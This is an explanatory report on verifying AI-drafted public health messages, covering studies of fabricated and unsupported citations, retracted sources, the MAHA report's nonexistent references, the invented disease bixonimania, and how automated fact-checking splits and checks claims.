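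PubMed numbers are even less reassuring, because an invented number will often belong to some article. PubMed has about 37 million records, numbered roughly in sequence. Saglain (2026), in *Real PMIDs, Wrong Papers*, asked two small Gemini models to judge 100 biomedical claims from memory and cite PubMed numbers. Of the 335 numbers they gave, 327 existed, but another language model judged only three of those articles relevant to the claim. For a claim about molecules that regulate inflammation, one model cited an article on eyeglasses for children. The models gave no titles, so a reader would have had to open each record to notice the mismatch.

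References that cannot be found need to be recorded separately from references that do not exist, because databases are incomplete. A clinic's report or an old pamphlet may appear in none of them. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of references in computing education research, called a reference hallucinated only if repeated manual searches failed and it contained verifiably made-up details, for example a journal issue that does not contain the cited article. Other researchers use looser rules. *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias* classed every article its reviewers could not retrieve as fabricated. Bernstein and colleagues' count included studies that PubMed does not index, some of which may be real.

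An agency should not publish a reference if nobody has a copy of the source, whether the source was "not found" or doesn't exist. An employee might still be able to recover a "not found" source by asking the local clinic for its report, but a reference to a nonexistent source has to be removed and the claim it supported checked again.

Web addresses need a slightly different check, because real pages disappear. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, looked up each dead address in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. A saved copy showed that the page had once existed, and they classed addresses with no copy as hallucinated. That is a reasonable guess, but the archive doesn't save everything, so some of those pages may have been real.

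Software can do much of this checking, but it raises many false alarms. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) ran five reference checkers on 104 references from three scholarly documents. They had already verified 71 by hand and found problems with the other 33, such as wrong authors, broken DOIs or sources that nobody could verify.

| Tool | Problem references caught (of 33) | Good references wrongly flagged (of 71) |
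|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

If an agency checked 100 references, two of them fabricated, RefChecker would probably flag both at these rates, along with about 50 good ones. Employees would have to check about half the list by hand, and they might start ignoring the warnings. Some false alarms came from errors in extracting references from PDF files, which an agency could reduce by giving the software a clean list. Others came from gaps in the databases. *HALLMARK* (2026) notes that a large AI conference that screened its submissions automatically also reported a significant rate of false alarms. The conference rejected papers only for confirmed hallucinations.

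### References written from memory

Seifi and Seyfi asked GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 for ten references on each of ten topics in neurocritical care, the intensive care of people with strokes, brain injuries and similar emergencies. They switched off web browsing, asked for articles from 2020 or later, and told the models not to make anything up. Two specialists checked all 300 references without knowing which model had written them.

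| Model | Any error | Serious error or fabricated | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23% | 10% | 8% |
| GPT-5.3 | 69% | 44% | 27% |
| Grok-4 | 73% | 66% | 50% |
| All three | 55% | 40% | 28.3% |

The first column of percentages includes everything from a misspelled author to a fabricated reference. DeepSeek-V3 clearly did best, though Seifi and Seyfi could not tell why. The gap in fabrication between GPT-5.3 and Grok-4 is less certain because each model answered each topic only once, and references in the same answer tend to go wrong together. All ten of Grok-4's references on dangerously high pressure in the skull were correct, but nine of its ten on brain monitoring were fabricated. So an agency that finds every reference in one generated leaflet correct can't assume that the next leaflet will be as good.

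Of the 85 fabricated references, 46 had no identifier and 36 had a wrong or broken one. Seifi and Seyfi counted the other three as having identifiers that resolved correctly to real papers, which they call the most dangerous situation because it offers false reassurance. But under their rules, an identifier was correct only if it led to a publication with the cited title and authors, so these references should not have counted as fabricated. The three may have been partial matches or coding mistakes. Linardon's 21 misleading DOIs are clearer evidence that an invented source can have a working link.

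A missing identifier was a weak sign that a reference was fabricated. Fabricated references lacked one more often, but 14% of fully accurate references also had none, and DeepSeek-V3 gave an identifier for every reference it fabricated.

Seifi and Seyfi tested the models without search, so their results do not give the error rate for chatbots that search or show how much search would have helped. Without search, a model has to reconstruct each reference from its training, and some articles from 2020 or later may have appeared after its knowledge cutoff. The request for exactly ten references also pushed the models to fill the list even if they had reliable information about fewer. The results are most relevant to an employee whose chatbot has browsing disabled or answers without searching.

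Linardon and colleagues tested whether familiar subjects are safer. In June 2025, they had GPT-4o write six short literature reviews, two on each of three mental disorders. One review in each pair was a general overview and the other covered digital treatments. Of the 176 references, 35 (19.9%) were fabricated:

| Disorder | Fabricated references |
|---|---|
| Major depression | 4 of 68 (6%) |
| Binge eating disorder | 17 of 60 (28%) |
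| Body dysmorphic disorder | 14 of 48 (29%) |

Depression is by far the best known and most studied of the three disorders. The pattern fits Kalai and colleagues' explanation for errors on rare facts. Asking for a specialized review instead of a general one had a less consistent effect. For binge eating disorder, GPT-4o fabricated 46% of the references in the specialized review and 17% in the general one, but for body dysmorphic disorder, the specialized review had the lower rate.

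Another 64 references were to real publications but contained errors, most often in the DOI. Altogether, 56% of the references were fabricated or contained errors. GPT-4o is an old model, and six reviews are a small sample, but the difference between disorders is large. A health department has more reason to worry about the references in a leaflet on an uncommon disease than in one on depression, though the depression reviews also contained four fabricated sources.

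### References written with search switched on

The most encouraging result comes from cardiology. In *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools*, Di Febo, Jeanneret Medina and colleagues (2026) asked the free version of ChatGPT-5, with web search available, for ten references at a time on four questions about a type of pacemaker treatment. They collected 154 eligible references from it between August 2025 and January 2026 and traced every one to a real source. Three AI tools built for finding research also produced no fabricated references.

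The researchers then asked ChatGPT-5 for longer lists, of 11 to 22 clinical studies, and it fabricated ten of the 59 references (17%). All ten came after the 11th place in their list. Nine were in the 22-item list, which also covered a new and broad subject, so the length, the subject or both could have caused the errors. The model may have run out of suitable studies and filled the remaining places with guesses. An agency can reduce this risk by asking for a few good sources and telling the model that a shorter list is acceptable.

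Bernstein and colleagues found more errors. In February and March 2026, they asked the paid version of ChatGPT-5 about 70 recommendations from orthopedic guidelines, five times each, and requested references. Of the 2,736 references, 195 (7.1%) were fabricated by their broad definition. Fewer than half of all the references were correct in every detail, and only 28 of the 350 answers had no errors in any reference. ChatGPT could search the web but was not required to, and the researchers did not record when it did, so some of the fabricated references may have been generated without a search. A single medical student graded each answer, so some grading mistakes are likely.

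Specialized tools have done well in small tests. In the hypospadias study, on surgery for a birth defect of the penis, the reviewers verified all 47 references from OpenEvidence, a medical search tool for clinicians, but classed 13 of DeepSeek's 39 as fabricated. In *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches*, Ettien, Downing and colleagues (2026) also found no fabricated references from OpenEvidence, but 81% of ChatGPT's distinct references were fabricated. These medical librarians ran their tests in August and September 2024, about two years before the paper appeared, so the ChatGPT figure is long out of date.

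A model that can search does not always use what it finds. *GhostCite* (2026) tested 13 models and found that online search had no consistent effect on their rates of invalid citations, which ranged from 14% to 95%. By contrast, when Saglain let the two Gemini models run up to four PubMed searches for each claim, they almost never cited an article that the searches had not returned. An agency that builds its own drafting tool can have software reject any reference that is not among the retrieved documents. If those documents are genuine, every reference that gets through will exist, although it may not support the claim.

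Even products that search heavily still cite unreliable web addresses. In a study of ten models and research agents, Rao and colleagues classed between 3% and 13% of the cited addresses as hallucinated, depending on the system. The highest rate, 13.3%, was for a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that runs many searches and writes a long report, with an average of 113 addresses per question. OpenAI's equivalent had a rate of 3.5%.

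Health was among the worst subjects in a second set of questions. In answers about healthcare and medicine, 17.4% of the web addresses Claude Sonnet 4.5 cited did not open, compared with 7.1% for GPT-5.1 and 5.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These figures include real pages that had moved or closed, but readers can't check a claim through a dead link, whether or not the page ever existed.

Automatic checking removed most of the bad addresses. Rao and colleagues gave the same three models a short program that tests each address and let them correct their answers. The share of addresses that did not open fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude. The paper also reports that 1.8% of GPT-5.1's final addresses were hallucinated, which is inconsistent with only 0.6% failing to open, so the exact improvement is uncertain. The program could not classify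 10% to 20% of the addresses, mostly because sites blocked it or required payment, so a person would have to open those.

### Fabricated references in medical journals

Fabricated references have also reached the research literature that health agencies rely on. *Fabricated citations* (Topaz, Roguin and Gupta, 2026), a letter in *The Lancet*, describes the largest audit of medical papers. The audit covers almost 2.5 million papers published between January 2023 and February 18, 2026, all from the open-access part of PubMed Central, a free archive of full articles.

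The papers contained 125.6 million references. Topaz and colleagues checked the 97.1 million that had a PubMed number and excluded the other 23%, which were mostly websites, books and reports. Their software compared each reference with the official record for its number and flagged mismatches. It then filtered out formatting errors, and a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, removed references that only abbreviated or garbled a real title. They searched for the remaining titles in PubMed, Crossref, Google Scholar and OpenAlex, a large catalog of research, and counted a reference as fabricated only if none of the four had it.

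They found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers, or about one in every 24,000 references checked. The share of papers with at least one rose quickly:

| Period | Papers with a fabricated reference |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 |

Most of the affected papers had only one or two fabricated references, but CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes a paper on urinary surgery in which 18 of 30 were fabricated, each credited to real urologists. Review articles had a 57% higher rate of fabricated references than other papers, which is worrying for agencies because they often use reviews to find out what the evidence shows.

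Three reviewers checked a sample of 500 entries and found that the system was right 91% of the time when it called a reference fabricated, so about 360 of the 4,046 may be false alarms. The team did not measure how many fabricated references the system missed. It could have missed many, because the analysis excluded any invented reference without a PubMed number, and more than half of the fabricated references in Seifi and Seyfi's test had no identifier. In Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, which produces medical reviews, called the findings serious but said the letter left out considerable detail about its methods.

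Zhao and colleagues got a much higher figure by searching for the titles of 111 million references and measuring how many they could not find each month. Typing errors and obscure sources made some references untraceable even before ChatGPT, so they counted only the increase above that earlier level. They estimated that 0.27% of references in PubMed Central were hallucinated by August 2025. That is about 8,140 in one month, twice as many as Topaz's team found in more than three years. Topaz and colleagues identified individual references and left out those without PubMed numbers, while Zhao and colleagues estimated a total that could include other new kinds of untraceable source. The true number for PubMed Central probably lies between the two.

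Neither audit proves that AI caused the rise. Topaz and colleagues could not determine the cause of any fabricated reference, and they name deliberate misconduct and paper mills (businesses that sell fraudulent research papers) as other possible causes. Changes in which journals the archive includes may also have contributed. Topaz and colleagues argue that the timing fits AI, because chatbots spread in late 2022 and 2023, papers take 100 to 200 days to publish, and the sharp rise began in mid-2024. But a paper written with ChatGPT soon after its release could have appeared by mid-2023, so the publishing delay explains only part of the gap. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the later rise may reflect the arrival of AI search and research assistants, which generate citations from web pages automatically.

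Zhao and colleagues also found more direct evidence. In a large collection of preprints (papers posted before peer review), those whose summaries showed more signs of AI writing also had more untraceable references. AI is therefore a likely cause of much of the increase. Paper mills aren't a fully separate explanation, because they can use chatbots too.

According to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026), publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the papers with fabricated references when the audit ended, and other papers were already citing some of the fabricated sources. Google Scholar can list a work simply because other papers cite it, so a fabricated source may appear to exist once several authors have copied it. An employee should find the article itself, or at least its page on the journal's site, before recording it as found.

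### The "Make America Healthy Again" report

In May 2025, US Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s "Make America Healthy Again" Commission published a report on the causes of chronic disease in children that cited more than 500 studies and other sources. A week later, NOTUS's *‘Make America Healthy Again’ Report Cites Nonexistent Studies* revealed that seven of those sources did not appear to exist.

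The references looked like ones that language models make up. One listed Katherine Keyes, an epidemiologist who studies teenagers' mental health, as first author of an article on anxiety during the pandemic, but she told NOTUS that she had not written it. Harold Farber, a children's lung specialist, said he had not written an article attributed to him on the overuse of steroid drugs for asthma. He had done similar research, but only on one insurance program in Texas, and he said the report's conclusion overgeneralized from it.

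For *How fake citations appeared in RFK Jr.'s MAHA report* (2025), Tuquero checked the Keyes reference. A search for the title found no such article, the DOI led to an error page, and the journal issue had a different article by different authors. Any one of these checks would have raised doubts before publication. Tuquero counts four of the seven articles as nonexistent and three as misdescribed. NOTUS, which did the original investigation, counts all seven as nonexistent and lists misdescribed studies separately, so its count is probably more accurate.

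The Washington Post reported that some web addresses in the references contained "oaicite," a string that ChatGPT users have seen in its output. This is strong evidence that someone used ChatGPT to prepare at least part of the reference list, but it does not prove that ChatGPT invented the seven sources. The government has not said how they got into the list. White House press secretary Karoline Leavitt blamed "formatting issues," which could explain a broken link but not an article that its supposed author denies writing. She referred questions about AI to the health department, which did not answer reporters.

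The White House posted a corrected version on the day NOTUS's findings drew questions at a press briefing. It replaced five of the seven sources with different ones and the other two with real studies by the same authors. The original report had cited the Keyes article to show that about 20–25% of adolescents had symptoms of anxiety and 15–20% had symptoms of depression. The new source, a KFF report, gave 21% and 17%, so the original numbers were about right even though their source did not exist. In the asthma section, however, the corrected version dropped the claim that doctors overprescribed drugs in an estimated 25–40% of mild cases and said only that there was evidence of overprescription.

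## Does a real source support the claim it is cited for?

After confirming that a cited article exists, an employee still has to check that it supports the specific claim attached to it and that it is an adequate basis for the advice. Whether it is adequate depends on how the researchers did the study, when they did it, whom they studied, and whether the journal has since retracted the article (formally withdrawn it, usually because of errors or misconduct).

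Suppose a hospital asks a model for a post about glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer. The draft says research has concluded that engineered particles from bone marrow stem cells may help treat the disease. It cites a real article that supports this claim, but the article is not an adequate source because the journal has retracted it. Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025) used this article to test chatbots in *AI misuse of retracted literature*. They left clinical trials out of their sample, so the article did not report one. Even without the retraction, it would be a poor reason for a patient to seek stem cell treatment.

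Whether a source is good enough depends partly on the message it is cited in. A laboratory study may be enough to support a sentence about what scientists are investigating, but not advice to ask a doctor about a treatment. An old guideline can fully support advice that is now outdated, as in the breast cancer screening example.

### SourceCheckup

Researchers at Stanford University and elsewhere built SourceCheckup, an automated procedure that measures how often cited sources support a model's medical statements. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, applied it to seven models, using 800 questions and 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. An earlier version of the paper, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), covers five models and 1,200 questions and describes the steps:

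1. The researchers downloaded 400 pages each from the Mayo Clinic's site for patients, UpToDate (a reference work for doctors) and r/AskDocs (a Reddit forum for medical questions). GPT-4 wrote one question from each page.
2. Each model gave a short answer to every question and listed its sources.
3. GPT-4 split the answers into separate statements, and software downloaded the text behind each working link.
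4. GPT-4 compared every statement with every source in the same answer. An answer with three statements and two sources needed six comparisons. A statement counted as supported if at least one of the sources backed it.

The last rule is lenient. A statement passes if any link in the answer supports it, even if the page linked next to it contains nothing relevant.

Three doctors separately judged 284 of the pairs, and GPT-4 agreed with their majority verdict 88% of the time. Any two doctors agreed with each other 85% of the time on average. Comparing these two figures slightly overstates GPT-4's performance, because a majority verdict is more stable than one person's. Each doctor matched the majority at least 90% of the time. But GPT-4 rarely rejected a statement wrongly. When doctors reviewed 110 statements that it had marked as unsupported, they agreed with it on 105.

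These are the results from January 2024:

| Model | Links that worked | Statements with support | Answers with support for every statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with web search | 99% | 69% | 54% |
| GPT-4 | 69% | 42% | 23% |
| Claude 2.1 | 62% | 25% | 14% |
| Mistral Medium | 54% | 22% | 12% |
| Gemini Pro | 41% | 14% | 8% |

Search nearly eliminated broken links, but almost a third of the statements still lacked support. In the 2025 version, about 30% of statements from a newer model, GPT-4o with web search, lacked support, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one unsupported statement. Across all seven models, between 50% and 90% of answers contained at least one.

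In the 2024 test, more than 20% of the answers from GPT-4 with search failed because they listed no sources, even though the researchers had asked for them. Of the answers that did list sources, roughly two-thirds must have had support for every statement. GPT-4 with search fully supported close to 80% of its answers to questions from Mayo Clinic pages, but only about 30% for questions from Reddit, which are closer to what the public asks.

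Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024), a summary by four of the researchers, describes two of the failures. In one, the model wrote that the criteria for gambling addiction apply equally to everyone, but the source it cited concluded that the evidence did not support this. In the other, the model recommended a starting dose of 360 joules for an older type of defibrillator and cited a source that discussed only the newer type, which uses less current. Both sources were on the right subject, so an employee who read only their titles would probably have approved both citations.

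### Measurements from 2026

Newer models have replaced all of those in the table. The most recent comparable measurement covers Google's AI Overviews. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, entered 3,611 questions from HealthBench into Google in September 2026 and got an overview for 96% of them. The overviews contained 12,175 statements with citations that the researchers could check, and a program called HallOumi classified 47.1% of these as supported by the cited pages. People then checked 100 of the program's classifications and found it too strict, so the researchers raised their estimate to 56.7%, plus or minus about 12 points. A fifth of all the statements in the overviews were factual claims with no citation.

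One parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The overview included advice to keep the child awake, but none of the pages it cited contained that advice.

The lower figure doesn't show that support has worsened since SourceCheckup, because the questions and the program that judged the answers were both different. Agnoli and colleagues cite a study of simpler, non-medical searches in which only 11% of the claims in AI Overviews lacked support.

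They also found that source support was almost useless for judging an answer's quality. Overviews that matched their sources more closely scored no better on physicians' rubrics for accuracy and completeness. Overviews with no citations earned 40% of the available points, compared with 39% for the others. This may be because Gemini, the model behind the overviews, writes mostly from its training and attaches sources afterward. The scoring also explains part of the result, because the overviews lost most of their points for omissions, which comparing statements with sources cannot reveal. A leaflet could cite a supporting source for every sentence and still omit the symptom that should send a reader to the emergency room.

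For 2,065 of the overviews, the physicians' rubric listed specific inaccurate or harmful claims to avoid, and 22.2% of these overviews made at least one of them.

An agency could require the exact words that support each claim, as well as a link. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, tested 14 models on this task. They gave the models relevant sections of four US guidelines on heart disease, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes, and asked 222 questions that another model had written from those guidelines. Each claim in an answer needed a word-for-word quote. Software checked that the quote was in the guideline, and a language model then judged whether it supported every part of the claim. When a quote supported only part of a claim because the model had added details, the same judge looked for support in the rest of the text the model had read. The table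 gives the results for five of the models.

| Model | Claims with a genuine quote | Claims that the quotes fully backed | Fully backed after searching the rest of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99% | 78% | 93% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98% | 76% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 74% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98% | 37% | 85% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 57% | 25% | 39% |

Claude Opus 5 did poorly mainly because its quotes were too short. For example, it wrote that a pregnant woman should be counseled about taking 81 mg of aspirin daily from the 12th week to reduce her risk of preeclampsia, a dangerous condition involving high blood pressure. Its quote supported the dose and purpose but didn't mention the 12th week. An employee would have to find that detail elsewhere in the guideline before publishing it.

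Added details of this kind accounted for 87% of the shortfalls across all 14 models. In another 9%, the model made a recommendation stronger than it was in the guideline, for instance by changing "should" to "must." In 4%, it applied advice to a wider group, such as giving everyone a recommendation meant for people with diabetes. These last two types are probably more harmful in a public message because they change the advice itself. Only two of about 7,000 claims with genuine quotes were outright contradictions.

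These results are close to a best case because the researchers made sure the guidelines contained the answers. Most models improved when the instructions explicitly required quotes for every point in a claim, and an agency could easily make that change.

ChatGPT's choice of sources appears to have improved more than its use of them. *Comparison of ChatGPT-Generated Patient Information on Testicular Cancer Across Two Assessment Periods* reports the results of asking ChatGPT the same questions in 2024 and 2026. A larger share of the sources were of high quality in 2026. The share that fully supported their claims changed less, and that change could be due to chance. Four of the eight answers with clinically relevant errors in 2024 were still misleading in 2026.

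### Bixonimania

A claim can match its source exactly and still be false because the source is false. The clearest example is bixonimania, an eye disease that Osmanovic Thunström invented and attributed to blue light from screens. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, her team published two blog posts and two preprints about it in early 2024.

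In *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström told Scientific American that she gave the fake paper's lead author a university because universities rank highly as sources of information. The university did not exist, and the author's name translates as "the Lying Loser." The acknowledgments thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise, and the methods section said the entire paper was made up.

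In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot described bixonimania as relatively rare, and Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms fit the disease. Some of these answers were to questions that named bixonimania, and others were to questions that only described discolored eyelids and blue light. In Osmanovic Thunström's own conversations, the chatbots first suggested common conditions such as allergies. They suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled those out and mentioned spending a lot of time at a screen. She has described individual conversations but has not reported how often chatbots made the mistake.

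She wanted to show how false material gets into training text. However, the chatbots gave these answers within a few months of the first posts, and developers usually take longer than that to train and release a model. The chatbots that could search the web may have found the posts there. In that case, a newer model would not solve the problem, because anyone can publish another false page.

The bixonimania preprints would have passed a check for existence, since they had titles, authors and working links. They would also have passed a check for support, because they stated that blue light causes the disease. Only a check of whether they were adequate evidence would have ruled them out. An employee could have done this by reading the methods section or looking up the university, and a rule against relying on preprints would have excluded them automatically.

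Such a rule has limits. A peer-reviewed article cited one of the preprints and described bixonimania as an emerging condition, and Osmanovic Thunström believes this made the models more likely to treat the condition as real. Until the journal retracted the article in March 2026, an employee who looked for a second, peer-reviewed source would have found one.

### Retracted studies

Language models are poor at recognizing retracted articles. A model's training text can include an article's findings but not its later retraction. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three open-weight models the titles and abstracts of 161 well-known retracted articles, with no internet access. The models labeled the article as not retracted in 82% to 88% of cases. When they did identify a retraction, they often gave the wrong reason for it.

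The models almost never labeled an article as retracted when it wasn't, making only 28 such errors when given the titles and abstracts of 34,070 articles that journals had not retracted. So when a model labels an article as retracted, it may well be right, but a label of "sound" means very little, because the models also gave that label to most retracted articles.

Chatbots with internet access do not reliably check whether an article has been retracted. Yao and colleagues asked ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 3 questions based on the conclusions of 93 retracted stem cell articles, such as which study had concluded that the particles might help treat glioblastoma. ChatGPT used a retracted article in 74 of its answers and mentioned the retraction in about 46 of those. Grok 3 used one in 69 answers and mentioned the retraction in 32. DeepSeek-V3 used only one retracted article, but it made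 up references in 82 of its answers.

The questions asked for a particular study, so an answer could correctly name a retracted article as long as it warned that the article had been retracted. ChatGPT left out the warning in more than a third of those answers, and Grok 3 in more than half. Someone drafting a health post would probably ask a broader question, such as whether stem cells can treat brain cancer, and might not notice which studies the answer relied on.

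Newer and more specialized tools also failed. Niederer, Hammer and colleagues, in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, asked nine free AI tools five standard questions about each of 15 retracted articles. ChatGPT 5 did best, but it answered all five questions correctly for only eight articles. Three tools marketed for scientific research (Consensus, SciSpace and ScienceOS) did not answer all five correctly for any article. When the researchers repeated their questions, about a quarter of Consensus's answers changed.

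An employee can check whether an article has been retracted by opening its PubMed record. The best time to do this is just before publishing the health message, because the journal may have retracted the article since the model wrote the draft.

### When several chatbots agree

An employee who doubts a claim might ask two more chatbots about it. Their agreement would be strong confirmation only if the chatbots made their mistakes independently. If three chatbots each get 10% of answers wrong and their errors are independent, all three will be wrong on only 1 question in 1,000. If all three take their answers from the same web page, and the page is wrong 10% of the time, they will all be wrong on 1 question in 10.

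Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT all described bixonimania as real, but one research team had invented the disease and written everything about it at that point. Asking all three would therefore have given no independent evidence that the disease existed.

The 2024 version of SourceCheckup found that different models often cited the same sites. The Mayo Clinic and a US National Institutes of Health site that hosts research articles together made up 26% to 43% of each model's citations. The models may still have relied on different pages, since each site has a huge number of them. Peng and Feng warn against treating agreement between chatbots as independent confirmation, but acknowledge that there is little direct evidence on how much consumer health chatbots rely on the same evidence.

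The same problem can arise without AI. A hospital blog, a newspaper and a government page may all report the same small trial, which makes them one piece of evidence, not three. To find independent confirmation, an employee has to trace the pages back to the original studies and check whether different researchers collected different data. Disagreement between chatbots is more useful than agreement, because if two give different doses for the same child, at least one is probably wrong.

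### Peng and Feng's proposal

Peng and Feng propose that readers should be able to trace each important claim to its evidence. They divide the information needed for this into five kinds of traceability. The table applies them to a generated post about the HPV vaccine.

| Kind | Information available to the reader | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Who or what wrote, reviewed and published the message, and when | A model drafted the post, and the county health department published it on December 1 |
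| Claim | The source for each claim | The recommended age links to the national vaccination schedule |
| Evidentiary | The source's type, date, population, limits and any retraction | The schedule is current and applies to children in the United States |
| Procedural | How the system produced the message, including retrieval and human review | The model retrieved the schedule that morning, and a nurse checked the draft |
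| Correction | What has changed since publication, and why | The department revised the age after new guidance |

Claim traceability helps a reader check whether a source supports a claim, and evidentiary traceability helps them judge whether that support is adequate. The other three kinds of traceability would help an agency find out where an error came from and notify people who had seen the old version.

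Peng and Feng also describe four things readers can do with this information: inspect the evidence, compare it with independent sources, adjust their confidence, and ask a professional when the stakes are high. The order can vary, and someone with severe symptoms should seek help at once instead of checking citations. The proposed safeguards become stricter as the possible harm increases. A general definition might need only a source list, a date, an AI label and a statement of uncertainty. Advice about medication or pregnancy would need verified, current guidance and either human review or a direct referral to a professional.

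They distinguish between evidence that is technically available and evidence that people can use. A link to a 200-page guideline makes the evidence available, but few parents will search it for one sentence about their child's vaccine. The quotes Zhang and colleagues asked for would reduce the searching, as long as they covered the whole claim.

Peng and Feng state that nobody has validated the framework, its suggested measurements or its risk levels. They developed it from a selective reading of earlier research and ran no experiment. They offer predictions that others could test, including that links for individual claims will help people match their confidence to the evidence better than a general list of sources will.

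An agency can keep such records internally without waiting for those tests, since its staff need the sources anyway to check a draft. The benefit of showing the records to the public is less certain. Agnoli and colleagues cite research in which people trusted a model's answers more when the answers included citations. A detailed record could therefore make a false message more convincing if it led to a real but worthless paper, as it would have for bixonimania.

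## How does an automated fact-check of a health message work?

An automated fact-check is a software procedure that splits a text into claims, finds evidence for each one and gives a verdict. Suppose a county health department asks a model for a social media post about folic acid and gets this draft:

> Want a healthy baby? Folic acid is a B vitamin that helps your body make new cells. Take 400 micrograms every day. A recent study found that it prevents 95% of neural tube defects, serious birth defects of the brain and spine. Your future family will thank you!

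The dose is correct. The CDC's *About Folic Acid* recommends 400 micrograms a day for all women who could become pregnant. The percentage is too high. The CDC's archived *PHS Recommendations* estimates that this dose could prevent 50–70% of cases of spina bifida and anencephaly, two common neural tube defects, if women took it before and during early pregnancy. The draft doesn't name the "recent study," so readers can't look it up.

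The draft also leaves out when to start, so a reader might wait for a positive pregnancy test and start too late. Neural tube defects happen in the first few weeks of pregnancy, often before a woman knows she is pregnant, so the CDC advises starting at least a month before conception.

### Splitting the post into claims

One sentence can be partly right. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, found that 40% of the sentences in ChatGPT's biographies mixed supported and unsupported information. The software therefore has a language model break the text into atomic claims, the smallest statements that can be true or false by themselves. The folic acid post contains six:

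- Folic acid is a B vitamin.
- Folic acid helps the body make new cells.
- Women who could become pregnant should take 400 micrograms of folic acid a day.
- Folic acid prevents 95% of neural tube defects.
- A recent study found that folic acid prevents 95% of neural tube defects.
- Neural tube defects are serious birth defects of the brain and spine.

The model has to reword some sentences, because "Take 400 micrograms every day" doesn't name the vitamin or the people who should take it. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) judges this step by three criteria. The two that matter most here are that each claim must follow from the original text, and that together the claims must cover everything in it that can be checked. A model that wrote "women should take 400 micrograms, starting a month before pregnancy" would fail the first criterion, and the checker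 would then approve a condition that readers of the post never see.

Medical sentences are easy to split badly because they often contain conditions. *MedScore* (Huang, DeLucia and colleagues, 2025) applied FActScore's instructions, which were written for biographies, to medical answers. One sentence advised seeing a specialist if certain tests were rare. The model dropped the "if" and produced separate claims that the tests were rare and that the doctors might recommend a specialist. A longer folic acid leaflet might include the CDC's recommendation of 4,000 micrograms a day for women who have had an affected pregnancy and are planning another. Without that condition, the claim becomes a recommendation for everyone, and the checker might reject a correct leaflet.

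Two reviewers judged the claims produced by splitting up three answers. They found 14 of 75 claims valid when the splitting followed FActScore's instructions, and 28 of 39 valid when it followed instructions written for medical answers. The sample is tiny, but the gap is wide enough that an agency should test the splitting step on its own leaflets before relying on it.

### Dropping what cannot be checked

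No evidence could confirm that a future family will be thankful, so the software drops that sentence, along with the opening question. It could also drop important advice. The method in *VERISCORE* (2024) ignores advice, opinion and fiction, and the rules in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) exclude instructions and suggestions. Under either set of rules, the software could drop "Take 400 micrograms every day" without checking the number. A draft that recommended 400 milligrams, a thousand times as much, would then get the same result as the correct one.

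Huang and colleagues avoid this by having the model turn advice into a statement, as in the list above. Health agencies need this step because so much of what they publish is advice. When Huang's team tried VERISCORE's method on 300 medical answers, it extracted no claims from 44 of them, although the team assumed that every answer contained something to check. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) reports a similar problem with a filter that discarded many checkable claims, and used a stronger model to recheck the discarded claims. An agency could also show the discarded sentences to an employee, who could notice a missing dose in seconds.

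When a message cites a "recent study", the software needs to check two claims, one about the study and one about its finding. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* treats "X reports Y" as a checkable fact about X. Huang and colleagues prefer to remove such openings because they can make Y harder to check correctly. But if the software only removes the opening, it never checks whether the study exists. If it only checks the full sentence, it could approve the message because the study is real, even when the study's number is badly wrong.

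### Finding evidence

The software next searches a collection of documents for passages about each claim. A keyword search looks for the same words, while a semantic search looks for similar meanings. Vladika and Matthes (2024), in *Comparing Knowledge Sources for Open-Domain Scientific Claim Verification*, found that semantic search usually led to better verdicts, partly because diseases and drugs often have several names. For example, it could match a claim about neural tube defects with a page that mentions only spina bifida. But semantic search sometimes returned passages on a related subject instead. For a claim about capsaicin patches and neck pain, it returned trials in which the patches had worked for a different kind of pain, while keyword search found a trial in which they hadn't worked for neck pain.

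Vladika, Domres and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*, built the whole procedure for questions about cancer treatment. They split treatment guidelines into overlapping passages of 512 tokens and retrieved the seven most similar passages for each claim. Running a new search for each claim worked better than reusing the passages the model had used to write its answer. Passages retrieved for a general question about folic acid, for instance, might not include any percentage.

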